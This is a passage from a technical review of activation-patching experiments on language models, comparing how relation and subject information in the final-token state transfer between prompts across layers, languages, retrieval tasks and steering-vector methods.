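In layers 9 to 17, the model usually answered by applying the donor's relation to the receiver's subject. In layers 18 to 32, it usually gave the donor's own answer. The pattern is the same for countries, foods, singers and athletes, so it probably doesn't depend on the kind of subject. In layers 9 to 17, the model also copied the donor's answer too rarely for the donor state to have simply contained a finished answer.

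The switch is abrupt. Transfer for capitals averages 3.3% over the 15 layers from 18 to 32, so if the averages weight each layer equally, transfer at layer 18 cannot have been above 50%. An experimenter who patches one or two layers too late could miss almost all of the effect.

The table does not name its model, although both models in the paper have 32 layers. In the late layers, the two figures for country–currency add up to 101.6%. Only one token can be the most probable, so unless the table contains an error, the transfer answer and the copied answer must have been the same in some pairs, as they would be for two countries that use the euro. There may be few such pairs, but they count as successes for both transfer and copying. Wang and colleagues report no patches with random vectors or unrelated donors in this experiment, so it cannot show alone how much of the transfer depends on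 the donor's relation.

The results for the early layers seem to conflict. In Mistral, the noise experiment found a relation effect from layer 4, but transplants ending in layers 5 to 8 transferred the relation less than 10% of the time. There is no conflict if the table comes from Llama, whose relation-only stage starts at layer 9. If it comes from Mistral, the difference in method may explain the gap. Noise destroys the receiver's relation words, so they can't interfere with a weak relation code. In a transplant those words are intact, and attention heads above the patch can read them again. The mediating effect also includes any rise in the answer's probability, while accuracy requires the answer to rank first.

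A result from Jang and colleagues shows that an early patch can sharply raise accuracy without transferring a relation. They trained Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, on the capitals of invented countries. The model could complete "The capital of X is" but failed on "- Capital of X:". At layer 4, they replaced the final-token state in the failing prompts with one from prompts in the working format. Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3% with a donor prompt about the same country's capital and to 95.1% with one about a different country's capital. With a donor prompt about a currency, the model still gave the capital, at 94.6% accuracy.

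The patch thus completely changed whether the model could answer but left the receiver's own relation intact. A random vector of the same length did not help the model answer. In a relation sweep, the corresponding outcome is "Paris", which could easily be misread as a sign that the donor state had no effect. However, the invented countries limit the comparison because the model may never have learned a currency that it could have given instead.

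The same experiments suggest that a donor prompt needs a subject, even though the aim is to transfer the relation without the subject. At layer 6 of Pythia-410M, donor states from prompts that didn't name a country restored only 2% of answers, compared with 70 to 78% for states from prompts that did.

### Agarwal's sweep

Agarwal tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2, which have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt bank is small, with 171 prompts: 33 each for capitals and official languages, 27 for plurals, 21 each for past tenses and present participles, and 12 each for opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols.

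The paper's main measure is the onset, the first layer where patched information controls the answer in more than a set share of cases. Agarwal computes one onset for the donor's relation and another for the donor's subject, which the paper calls the entity. The transfer and copying rates below come from a separate run with different subjects, called the wrong-entity control, and are for the layer where transfer peaked in each model.

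| Model (layers) | Relation onset, threshold 0.4 | Relation onset, threshold 0.5 | Peak transfer layer | Transfer at peak | Copying at peak | Subject onset, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 6 | 14 | 14 | 0.818 | 0.038 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 10 | 14 | 14 | 0.788 | 0.000 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | 16 | 22 | 26 | 0.811 | 0.000 | 32 |
| Phi-2 (32) | 14 | 18 | 20 | 0.864 | 0.114 | 24 |

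The transfer and copying columns are the main evidence. When the donor and receiver prompts had different subjects, inserting a donor state from the middle layers changed 79 to 86% of answers to the donor's relation but kept the receiver's subject. Copying was absent in two models and reached 11% only in Phi-2, so it cannot account for the transfers.

The relation onset is weaker evidence because it comes from donors that share the receiver's subject, so this curve cannot show where the transfer window closes. The early part of the curve is more reliable. The donor's subject starts to determine the output only several layers later, so the state is unlikely to have already held a finished answer when the relation first took effect.

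Onsets also depend on the chosen threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the relation onset from layer 6 to layer 14 and shrinks its lead over the subject from 12 layers to 4. The order of the onsets is more robust than the gap between them, since the relation came first in all four models at each of the four thresholds Agarwal tried, from 0.2 to 0.5. The subject onset barely moves between thresholds, so the subject's rise must be much steeper than the relation's.

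The control patches cover what the 2024 experiment left open:

| Model | Self-patch: answer unchanged | Unrelated donor: peak relation transfer | Unrelated donor: peak overwriting | Random vector: highest rate of transfer or copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 3.0% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 93.2% | 0.8% |

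Random vectors almost never produced either of the donor-related answers at any layer, so it is unlikely that the model answers "French" merely because the patch suppresses "Paris". Unrelated donors transferred the relation in at most 3% of cases.

In late layers, though, unrelated donors overwrote the answer in more than 90% of cases. By then the final-token state largely determines the next word, so almost any donor will replace the answer with its own. Late-layer copying is therefore poor evidence about how the model represents subjects, even though Agarwal's label for copying, "entity wins", suggests that the donor's subject overrode the donor's relation.

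### One experiment or two

Agarwal also reports a "both-change competition" experiment, in which the donor differs from the receiver in both relation and subject entity, and counts how often each "wins". Relation wins are more common in the middle layers and entity wins are more common in the late layers, with the crossover near the subject onset. In all four models, relation wins peak at the same layer as transfer in the wrong-entity control, which Agarwal calls convergent evidence.

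The wrong-entity control and the both-change experiment test the same thing. Both pair a donor and a receiver that differ in relation and subject, and both count transfer and copying, though under different names. The published rates suggest that the experiments are also the same size. To three decimals, every transfer and copying rate from the wrong-entity control matches a whole number of cases out of 132 (0.811 is 107/132 and 0.864 is 114/132), as does every rate in the controls for the both-change experiment.

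Agarwal stores the wrong-entity results in a separate file, so they may come from separate runs with different pairings of subjects. Either way, they come from testing the same contrast on the same models, with items from the same small bank. The matching peaks therefore show that the result is repeatable under those conditions, but they don't add independent evidence. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are more useful for that because they used other models, other prompts and mostly other relations.

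With 132 independent pairs, a rate of 0.80 would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the differences between the four models could easily be due to chance. The true margin is wider because the same subjects recur across pairs. It is not clear which relations the pairs come from, but the country, verb and adjective prompts total exactly 132, and these are the families in which two relations apply to the same subjects. If the pairs come from these prompts, half are about countries and half are about grammar.

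### Choosing a layer

The middle of the network is a reasonable first guess, but a layer number from one model does not carry over to another. Transfer peaked 44% of the way through the layers in Llama-3-8B and 72% of the way through in Qwen2.5-3B. Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 both have 32 layers, but their peaks are at layers 14 and 20. Agarwal reports only even layer numbers, which suggests a sweep of every other layer. That is a sensible way to start, followed by a finer sweep around the peak and around the point where copying takes over.

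The two papers also report windows of different widths. Wang and colleagues report average transfer of 82 to 91% over nine layers of a 32-layer model, while Agarwal's best single layer in Llama-3-8B reached only 79%. Wang and colleagues filtered their facts, used many receivers that had no definite answer to displace, and named the subject first in their template, all of which could contribute to the difference. A researcher who uses competing relations with definite answers, like capital and language, would probably find a window closer to Agarwal's.

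No layer in either paper is known to move the subject alone, which would make the model answer "Tokyo". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests why such a layer might not exist. The paper patched Llama on questions that combine a weekday with an offset in days. Replacing the last-token state at layer 15 changed the offset and kept the receiver's weekday 81% of the time, but no layer at that position changed the weekday and kept the offset. The paper attributes this to the offset always reaching the last token before the weekday, so a state that holds the weekday already holds the offset. If relations and subjects arrive in the same order, a range of layers has the relation alone at the last token but none has the subject alone, and an experimenter who wants to move only the subject has to patch at the subject's own token.

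The best-looking layer's rate in the sweep will be slightly too high, because the maximum of many noisy rates tends to be one that noise has raised. Agarwal's peak rates have this bias. Choosing the layer on one set of pairs and reporting its rate on another avoids it. Gao and Gao do this for attention heads, which they select on one draw of prompts and confirm on a fresh one. With only 33 countries in the bank, a split would leave few subjects on each side, which is a good reason to collect more facts before running the sweep.

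## Repeating the test with other wordings, languages and retrieval tasks

In both of the sweeps that tested relation transfer directly, the donor and receiver prompts had the same sentence frame. Wang and colleagues put the subject first, as in "Given France, the capital of this country is", and Agarwal put the relation first, as in "The capital of France is". The transfer could therefore depend on that frame. If the final-token state holds a general request for a capital, it should also work in a receiver prompt with a different word order or in a different language. A similar transfer might even work in reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text and the model doesn't have to recall it.

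### Word order

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested word order with the relation-first templates "Tell me that the <relation> of <subject> is" and "If I want to know the <relation> of <subject>, the answer is". They repeated their noise-and-restore experiment on these prompts, without transplanting anything between them. The relation still took effect in earlier layers than the subject, but the gap was smaller, and they describe the three stages as less obvious than before. The figure's caption has "obvious" instead, probably by mistake, since they go on to explain the weaker pattern in the text. They tentatively attribute it to position bias, meaning that the attention a token receives depends partly on its place in the prompt.

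All eight of Agarwal's templates put the relation first, yet about four in five patched answers followed the donor's relation at the best layer, so this word order does not prevent transfer. This finding may not conflict with the noise result, because noise has a side effect that a transplant does not.

In "Given France, the capital of this country is", noise on "capital" cannot change the earlier state at "France". In "Tell me that the capital of France is", the subject comes after the noisy word, so the noise also damages the state at "France". Restoring the final-token state brings back the relation, but later layers still have to extract the answer from a damaged subject state. The measured relation effect would therefore shrink even if the final-token state held the same relation code in both prompts. A transplant avoids this problem because the receiver's subject state is intact.

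A second possibility is that the last token receives a little information about the subject early on when it directly follows the subject, as in "France is". That information could raise the probability of "Paris" in a prompt whose own subject is noisy, which would count as a subject effect. In a transplant, it would have to outweigh an intact subject to change the answer. This explanation fits only one of the two templates, because in the other the words "the answer" separate the subject from the last token. The two papers also use different models, which may account for some of the gap.

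Testing all four combinations of subject-first and relation-first donors and receivers, with the same facts and the same model, would separate these explanations, but neither paper did this. Wang and colleagues came closest in another experiment, where they inserted vectors extracted with their subject-first template into relation-first questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?" The model usually answered for the inserted relation.

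The two papers' results on grammar also seem to conflict. For past tenses and comparatives, Wang and colleagues found a strong subject effect from the first layer, while the relation effect rose gradually. They suggest that applying a grammatical rule takes few layers, and they list these relations as a limit of their method. But probably half of Agarwal's 132 test pairs were about grammar. If so, at least 38 of those 66 transferred in Llama-3-8B, the model with the lowest transfer rate, even if every country pair succeeded. The noise experiment may exaggerate the subject's role here, since a state that encodes "walk" already makes "walked" more likely, regardless of the relation in the prompt.

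### Questions about a text in the prompt

Variengien and Winsor ran the widest set of transplants in 2023, on 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Their ORION collection has 15 retrieval tasks in six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern matching and code. One typical prompt contains a short story about Christopher, a veterinarian in Valencia, and a question about the city, his name or his job. The question is the request $R$, which corresponds to the relation, and the story is the context $C$, which corresponds to the subject. If the donor's question is about the city, the transplant should make the model name the city in the receiver's story, even though the receiver's question is about something else.

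They patched the final-token state at every layer and averaged the results over 100 random prompt pairs per task. They dropped the model-task pairs where the model could not solve the task reliably, which left 106. In 98 of these, the answer to the donor's request, applied to the receiver's context, reached a normalised probability of at least 70% at the best layer.

Variengien and Winsor's most detailed sweep is for Pythia-2.8b on a question-answering task in which every prompt ends with "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark. Patches before layer 13 left the receiver's own answer at its normal probability. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the receiver's story as accurately as it answers ordinary questions. Normalised accuracy for this transfer jumped from 0 at layer 14 to 1 at layer 15. From layer 27 on, the model mostly gave the donor's own answer.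 Despite the sudden jump, they think the model works out the question over several layers at the question's own tokens, rather than in a single layer, and that attention then moves the result to the last token.

They describe each sweep with three limit layers. With the two swapped labels put right, these are:

- $L_1$, the last layer at which the receiver's own answer, $R_2(C_2)$, stays above 80% normalised probability;
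- $L_2$, the layer at which the transfer answer, $R_1(C_2)$, peaks;
- $L_3$, the first layer at which the donor's own answer, $R_1(C_1)$, exceeds 80%.

For Pythia-2.8b they are layers 13, 16 and 27. In every model that could solve this task, some layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network gave the transfer answer more than 80% normalised probability. The range looked the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon.

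The 70% threshold is less strict than it sounds because normalised probability does not correct for pairs in which both prompts make the same request. The question-answering tasks have only three requests, so a patch with no effect would score about 33%, and reaching 70% overall requires only about 55% on the pairs with different requests. The stories also draw each detail from a list of three to five values, so two stories often share a city, and copying the donor's answer then looks like transfer. Neither problem can explain the Pythia-2.8b result, because normalised accuracy corrects for repeated requests and copying alone would match the transfer answer in only a minority of pairs.

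The paper's summary score is easier still to satisfy. It averages the accuracy of the expected answer at the three limit layers. With $A_\ell[y]$ for the share of pairs that produce answer $y$ after a patch at layer $\ell$, and the same label swap corrected, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(A_{L_1}[R_2(C_2)] + A_{L_2}[R_1(C_2)] + A_{L_3}[R_1(C_1)]\big)$$

After normalisation, 91 of the 106 combinations score above 85%. But the definitions of $L_1$ and $L_3$ select layers where the first and third terms are already high. If both are perfect, a combination can reach 85% with a score of just 55% on the middle term, the only one that measures transfer. The count of 98 out of 106 is therefore more informative.

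### Mixed templates, random strings and distractors

Another task mixes three question templates, which vary in the lead-in to the answer and in whether the question comes before or after the story. Transfer still worked when the donor and receiver prompts had different forms. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the patched state reflects the meaning of the question rather than the surface features of the text. This is better evidence about word order than the noise experiment because it comes from transplants between prompts with different orders, although the questions are about stories rather than remembered facts.

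The patched model could still retrieve a different attribute when the prompt gave the relation before the story or the subject. With the question first, the model could in principle have kept only the information needed to answer it while processing the story, leaving nothing for the donor's request to retrieve. The same could have happened at "France" in "The capital of France is", where the model has already processed "capital of".

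The induction task was the notable exception, since no layer produced clear transfer in large models. Its prompts list ten pairs of random strings, such as "axRPX:ISNak", five times in shuffled order, and then give the first half of one pair, which is the request, for the model to complete. Variengien and Winsor hypothesized, but did not test, that the task is so simple that large models do both steps redundantly in the same layers, with some heads copying the request to the last token while others are already looking up the match. No single layer would then hold the request without the answer. If they are right, the lack of a transfer window is a result of timing and does not show that the request and the answer are encoded jointly.

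Llama 2 70b was also unusual because its best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task, and was layer 42 for factual recall, translation and induction. In other models, induction peaked earlier than the other tasks. Falcon 40b, the nearest in size, did not have its best layers clustered this way, so scale may not be the cause.

In a separate experiment, Variengien and Winsor tested whether one donor state could protect a model from misleading text. They added a distractor to each story that led the model to name the wrong city. For Pythia-12b, the distractor was a Russian sentence repeated seven times, and accuracy fell to 15.5%. Replacing the final-token state with one from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. A different distractor reduced Pythia-410m's accuracy to 0%, and the patch raised it to 70.5%. Without a distractor, the patch changed accuracy by at most three percentage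 points. All the prompts asked for the city, so the patch supplied a clean copy of the same request rather than a different request. The result still shows that one donor state can work in many receivers, including some with text that would otherwise override the question.

### Facts the model has to remember

In 13 of the 15 ORION tasks, the prompt contains the answer. The model can copy "Valencia" from the story, whereas "The capital of France is" doesn't contain "Paris". Most of the 98 successes are therefore evidence about retrieval from a text rather than about factual relations.

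The other two tasks do require the model to recall facts. One asks about 94 countries, with questions such as "What is the capital of France?", and the other asks for the gender, continent or nationality of 243 well-known people. Each prompt begins with a few solved examples and ends in "Answer:". Variengien and Winsor built these datasets because they needed every relation to apply to every subject, which is not the case in CounterFact, a standard set of factual prompts. They kept only subjects for which GPT-2 could answer every question, so the facts are easy.

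They report that, as in the stories, the donor's relation moved and the receiver's subject stayed at intermediate layers. This extends relation transfer to ordinary questions, which Agarwal did not test, and to a model with 70 billion parameters. But in these datasets, the donor's relation can have the same answer for both subjects, as with the gender of two men or the continent of two African countries, and transfer then looks the same as copying the donor's answer. Capitals do not have this problem, so results for each relation would be more convincing than the average for each task.

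Both prompts always came from the same task, so these experiments do not show whether a request for a city in a story would also retrieve a city from memory.

### English donors and receivers in other languages

A relation code that works across languages cannot depend much on particular words. In a 2024 paper revised in 2025, Fierro and colleagues tested this on XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion). They used facts that each model could complete correctly, in English and ten other languages. The donor prompt was always in English.

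The researchers first used pairs of English prompts with different relations and subjects, such as "The capital of France is" as donor and "The language spoken in Germany is" as receiver. The usual sequence appeared in 1,000 pairs. In this example, patches from middle layers produced "Berlin" and patches from later layers produced "Paris". The switch to "Paris" came at about the layers where projecting attention and MLP outputs onto the vocabulary first reveals the answer. If the state had held the answer earlier in a form that the projection could not detect, earlier patches would already have copied it.

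The other two pairings change the language. The table shows what each possible answer would look like for a Spanish receiver.

| | Same relation, different subjects | Same subject, different relations |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | France's capital is | France's capital is |
| Receiver | La capital de Alemania es | El idioma oficial de Francia es |
| Receiver's own answer | Berlín | francés |
| Receiver's answer in English | Berlin | French |
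| Donor's answer in Spanish | París | París |
| Donor's own answer | Paris | Paris |

When the subject is the same, "París" suggests that the donor state carried the relation but not yet the output language. But the state could also have encoded Paris in a language-neutral form, which later layers then put into Spanish. If so, the same-relation pairs should produce "París" too. In those pairs, the donor's answer appeared in the receiver's language at most 9% of the time in XGLM and 7% in EuroLLM, for any language, so in most cases the state did not yet encode Paris.

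In the same-relation pairing, the common result was "Berlin", spelled in English. The state that produces it carries the donor's language, but the subject still comes from the receiver. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the layers that produce "París" in the same-subject pairing come before those that produce "Berlin" in the same-relation pairing. The last token therefore gets the relation first, then the output language, then the answer.

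The rates below are for the six languages in which Fierro and colleagues had enough facts to analyse all three models. A pair appears to count as a success if patching at any layer gave the answer, which is a looser standard than requiring success at a single given layer.

| Receiver language | Receiver's answer in English (same relation): XGLM / EuroLLM / mT5 | Donor's answer in the receiver's language (same subject): XGLM / EuroLLM / mT5 |
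|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% / 34% / 22% | 18% / 42% / 1% |
| Vietnamese | 34% / 16% / 20% | 9% / 4% / 1% |
| Turkish | 16% / 25% / 26% | 36% / 57% / 3% |
| Russian | 51% / 64% / 36% | 65% / 62% / 6% |
| Ukrainian | 21% / 63% / 32% | 17% / 66% / 4% |
| Arabic | 40% / 66% / 32% | 40% / 53% / 2% |

The evidence that models represent a relation independently of language is strong for Russian and Arabic and weak for Vietnamese. EuroLLM's training data did not include Vietnamese, but XGLM's did, so missing training data cannot explain the low Vietnamese rates in both models. XGLM's rate for Ukrainian comes from only 35 pairs. Even the better rates are mostly below those from English-only transplants, which is unsurprising because the patched model has to get both the fact and the language right.

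The probability of the receiver's own answer, "Berlín" in the example, provides a second kind of evidence. When donor and receiver shared a relation, middle-layer patches in XGLM and EuroLLM barely lowered this probability, and in some languages they raised it. So a state the model built from English words could be more useful than the one it built from the receiver's own words. When the relations differed, the probability fell in earlier layers for every language except Turkish and Korean. This contrast makes it unlikely that middle-layer patches were harmless simply because later layers did not use them.

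The order in which a model determines the relation and the language may depend on the task. Fierro and colleagues cite a study of translation by Dumas and colleagues, which found that the model determined the output language first and the concept afterwards. Fierro and colleagues reconcile this with their own finding by treating the final-token state as a description of the task to perform. In a translation prompt, the output language is the central part of that task, much as the capital-of relation is in a factual prompt.

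### Why mT5 leaves the question open

mT5 has two stacks of layers. An encoder reads the whole prompt, with a marker where the answer belongs, and a decoder then writes the answer. Fierro and colleagues patched the last token in the decoder. With both prompts in English, they found relation transfer at layers 15 to 21, so the decoder's state does carry a movable relation code. But the output language arrived at about layers 15 to 19. With so much overlap, there may be no layer at which the state holds the relation and not the language, and "París" almost never appeared in the same-subject pairing.

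The difference in architecture is a plausible explanation. In a decoder-only model, the states at "capital" and "France" change from layer to layer, so the last token has to attend to each at a layer where it holds the needed information. mT5's decoder attends to the same final encoder states at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect relation and language at different layers.

The low rates in mT5 could mean that the relation and the language are entangled. They could equally mean that the two are separate but arrive together, so that replacing the whole state moves both. The same problem has been proposed for induction in large models. Fierro and colleagues leave the question open and suggest examining what the decoder attends to when each kind of information arrives. An experimenter could also patch the outputs of individual attention heads, which might move the relation without the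 language even when both reach the last token in the same layers.

Using only English donor prompts is another limit. If multilingual models do much of their intermediate processing in a form close to English, as some researchers suspect, English donors may work unusually well. Transplants from Russian into Arabic, or from Spanish into English, would test whether the languages share the same relation representation. The attention-knockout results in *Paths Not Taken* are encouraging because relation and subject information reached the last token over the same range of layers in English and non-English prompts, though similar timing does not guarantee that the states are interchangeable.

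### Which models the tests cover

| Work | Models in the transplants | Prompts | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variengien and Winsor | 18 models, 0.125 to 70 billion parameters | 15 retrieval tasks | the prompt in 13 tasks, memory in 2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct or Llama-2-7B-Chat | subject first | memory |
| Fierro and colleagues | XGLM, EuroLLM, mT5-xl | English donors, 11 receiver languages | memory |
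| Agarwal | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 | relation first | memory |

The largest model in these tests is Llama 2 70b, from 2023. The newest models tested on remembered facts are from 2024 and include Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. None of the tests used a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

In a related test, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues used a 2025 model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text (*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, 2026). They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and receiver prompts differed in both image and question. The researchers arranged the panels so that each of five possible effects of a patch would produce a different letter: no change, answer copying, or transfer of the request, the donor's layout, or a pointer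 to a particular panel.

At the last token, transfer of the request never exceeded 6.2% at any layer. Patches up to layer 20 changed almost nothing, and patches from layer 30 on copied the donor's answer. At layers 23 to 29, the model answered with the letter in the receiver's image from the panel that had held the answer in the donor's image. By then the state encoded something closer to "read panel four" than "find the heart".

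The model had already matched the request to the image at an earlier token, the word that names the shape. When Gandikota and colleagues patched the queries of eight attention heads at that word, the model answered the donor's request using the receiver's own image in 81% of cases. A request can therefore be transplanted even if a sweep of the last token shows no transfer. This result does not apply directly to factual recall, where transfer at the last token does occur, but it is a good reason to patch earlier positions too when testing a new kind of task.

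## Inserting or adding an extracted relation vector

A full transplant moves the donor's whole final-token state, while relation vectors are meant to be more selective. A researcher extracts the vector once, from one donor run or an average over many, then inserts it into other prompts or adds it to their states.

### Replacing, adding and adding a difference

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, cover replacing and adding with one formula:

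$$h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the receiver's final-token state after the chosen layer, $v$ is the extracted vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. Replacing sets $\alpha = 0$, which removes the receiver's own relation code from the last token, although later attention heads can read the word "capital" again. Adding sets $\alpha = 1$, which keeps the receiver's code, so both relations can influence the output and $\lambda$ affects which one dominates.

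A difference vector is also added, but it comes from two sets of donor prompts that ask for different relations, $A$ and $B$, about the same subjects $S$:

$$v = \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad \mu_A = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} h(s, A)$$

where $h(s, A)$ is the final-token state of the prompt that asks for relation $A$ of subject $s$. If $A$ is language-of and $B$ is capital-of, adding $v$ puts in the language code and takes out the capital code in one step.

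As a toy example, suppose a state has only two numbers. The first represents the relation (2 for language, −2 for capital), and the second represents the subject (1 for France, 3 for Japan). The mean language state over the two countries is (2, 2) and the mean capital state is (−2, 2), so the difference vector is (4, 0). The receiver, "The capital of France is", starts at (−2, 1).

| Operation on (−2, 1) | Result | Effect |
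|---|---|---|
| Replace with the mean language state | (2, 2) | Language, with the subject halfway between France and Japan |
| Add the mean language state, $\lambda = 1$ | (0, 3) | No clear relation, and Japan's subject value |
| Add the mean language state, $\lambda = 2$ | (2, 5) | Language, with a subject value that fits neither country |
| Add the difference vector, $\lambda = 1$ | (2, 1) | Exactly the state for the language of France |

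The difference vector works because the subjects cancel. If the language prompts had been only about Japan and the capital prompts only about France, the difference would have been (2, 3) − (−2, 1) = (4, 2). Adding that to the receiver would give (2, 3), the state for the language of Japan, so the model would answer "Japanese".

Real states may not split so neatly. Write a state as a part $c$ that all the prompts share, a subject part $u_s$, a relation part $q_r$ and a remainder $e_{s,r}$ that depends on the combination:

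$$h(s, r) = c + u_s + q_r + e_{s,r}$$

$$\mu_A - \mu_B = q_A - q_B + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(e_{s,A} - e_{s,B}\big)$$

The shared part and the subject part always cancel. If the remainders are zero, adding the vector moves every subject's state to exactly the right place. If they are large, the vector shifts the state for France by the average for all countries, which may be wrong for France. This mismatch is one form of entanglement. The remainder should grow in late layers, where the state contains the answer, because an answer such as "French" depends on both the subject and the relation.

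A difference vector is also suited only to prompts that express the relation it subtracts. If the prompt is "The currency of France is", adding the language-minus-capital vector subtracts a capital code that isn't present and leaves the currency code in place.

### Inserting a relation where there is none

Inserting a relation vector is easiest when the receiving prompt has no relation to replace. Wang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat prompts of the form "Given France," or "France-" and inserted a relation state at the last position, in the layers where their noise experiment had found only a relation effect. These prompts don't specify an attribute, so the inserted state has to specify one.

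The paper reports accuracy close to that of the full prompt for most relations, naming companies' CEOs and stars' constellations as exceptions. It shows the rates in a bar chart and gives no exact figures in the text. In a few cases, inserting the vector did better than the full prompt, so the test must have included facts that the full prompt gets wrong.

The comparison lacks a baseline that uses the same short prompt with nothing inserted. A model that reads "Roberto Clemente-" might well continue with "baseball" anyway, so without this baseline it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the relation state.

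Wang and colleagues also checked whether the donor's subject matters. They repeated the test with states extracted from prompts about different subjects and, based on the standard deviation, describe the accuracy as relatively stable. Because each accuracy is an average over receivers, this check would reveal a donor subject that works badly with all receivers but could miss one that fails with only a few.

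The other evidence is a t-SNE plot, which projects the vectors into two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. The vectors form one cluster per relation. But the donor prompts for a relation differ only in the subject, so some clustering would come from the shared words alone. The wide gaps between clusters are also weak evidence, because t-SNE does not preserve large distances.

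### Rewriting the relation in a question

In a second experiment, which Wang and colleagues call relation rewriting, the receiver is a question that already names a relation. In their example, inserting a capital-of state into "What is the currency of Germany?" should make the model answer "Berlin". They multiply the inserted state by a factor $\gamma$ to control its strength. For each relation, they combined 10 subjects with 100 other relations to get 1,000 questions. As a baseline, they left the model unchanged and appended a correction to the question: "Actually, I am asking the capital city."

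| Inserted relation | Appended correction | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1.5$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country–capital | 15.8% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Country–language | 13.5% | 87.2% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Country–currency | 12.6% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Superhero–true name | 11.9% | 71.5% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Food–color | 10.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Singer–band | 9.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
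| Company–CEO | 8.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Superhero–enemy | 8.3% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Company–headquarters | 5.7% | 85.1% | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Athlete–sport | 4.4% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Food–country | 1.8% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.9% |

The insertion clearly works, but the receiving prompts were easier to override than the illustration suggests. The list of 100 relations includes "the viscosity of", "the buoyancy of" and "the outcome of", but not currency, capital or language. Most of the questions about Germany therefore had no definite answer for the inserted relation to displace. With only 10 subjects per relation, a single country that always failed would lower the success rate by 10 percentage points.

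Doubling the strength has little effect, changing no relation by more than 2.3 points and leaving capitals at 86.5% throughout. This bears on whether the vector replaces the receiver's state or is added to it, which the paper does not state outright. The paper gives no formula for the insertion, but its wording suggests replacement. It describes the method as covering the original relation and, elsewhere, as "replacing the relational representations".

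The flat rates also suggest that the inserted state replaces the receiver's rather than being added to it. Mistral and Llama 2 rescale the state to a standard size before each attention or MLP sublayer. With replacement, the next attention sublayer therefore gets the same input whether $\gamma$ is 1 or 2, and the only difference is that later layers' contributions are smaller relative to the state when $\gamma$ is 2. With addition, doubling the vector would strengthen its relation relative to the receiver's, and the rates would probably change more. They could still stay flat if the inserted relation already prevailed in almost every case at $\gamma = 1$, so replacement is likelier but not certain.

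The baseline is much weaker evidence than it looks. An instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters should be able to follow "Actually, I am asking the capital city" more than one time in six, and the 1.8% for the country of a food is even more surprising. The scoring is a likely cause. Wang and colleagues state only that they check whether the output matches the inserted relation, but elsewhere in the paper they score the next token. A chat model might reply "The capital of Germany is Berlin", which is correct but would be marked wrong if only the first token were scored.

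The insertion avoids this problem because the donor template ends in "is", and the state carries over the cue that the answer comes next. In the paper's examples of longer outputs, the model starts with the answer, as if completing a sentence. When asked to introduce France with a capital-of state inserted, it begins "Paris, also known as the City of Light". When asked about milk with a taste-of state, it begins "sour, sweet, or bitter".

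So the 15.8% does not establish the paper's conclusion that changing a representation works better than changing the prompt. A fairer baseline would end the corrected question with "The answer is", or score the whole reply. The relation state evidently carries an answer format as well as a relation, so interpreting the subject-only experiment requires the same caution.

### Steering with difference vectors

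Agarwal tested difference vectors in 2026 on the four models from the layer sweep. The relation directions are mean differences between prompts with the same subject but different relations. Each subject direction, which the paper calls an entity direction, comes from a specific pair of prompts with the same relation but different subjects. All rates below are for strength 1.

| Model | Relation, middle layers | Relation, late layers | Subject, middle layers | Subject, late layers |
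|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.626 | 0.612 | 0.065 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 0.589 | 0.162 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.620 | 0.407 | 0.009 | 0.430 |
| Phi-2 | 0.682 | 0.764 | 0.253 | 0.859 |

In the middle layers, adding one averaged vector redirected the model to the new relation in 62 to 77% of cases, while random directions scored at most 0.015. Replacing the whole state worked in 79 to 86% of cases at each model's best layer. The gap is consistent with the added vector competing with information already in the state, but the two experiments differ in other ways, and adding the vector at a strength above 1 might have closed some of the gap.

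The late-layer rates are more surprising, because a full replacement in late layers mostly copies the donor's answer. The relation directions still worked there in 41 to 76% of cases, and in Phi-2 they worked better in late layers than in middle ones. They don't copy a donor's answer because a mean over many countries contains no single country's answer.

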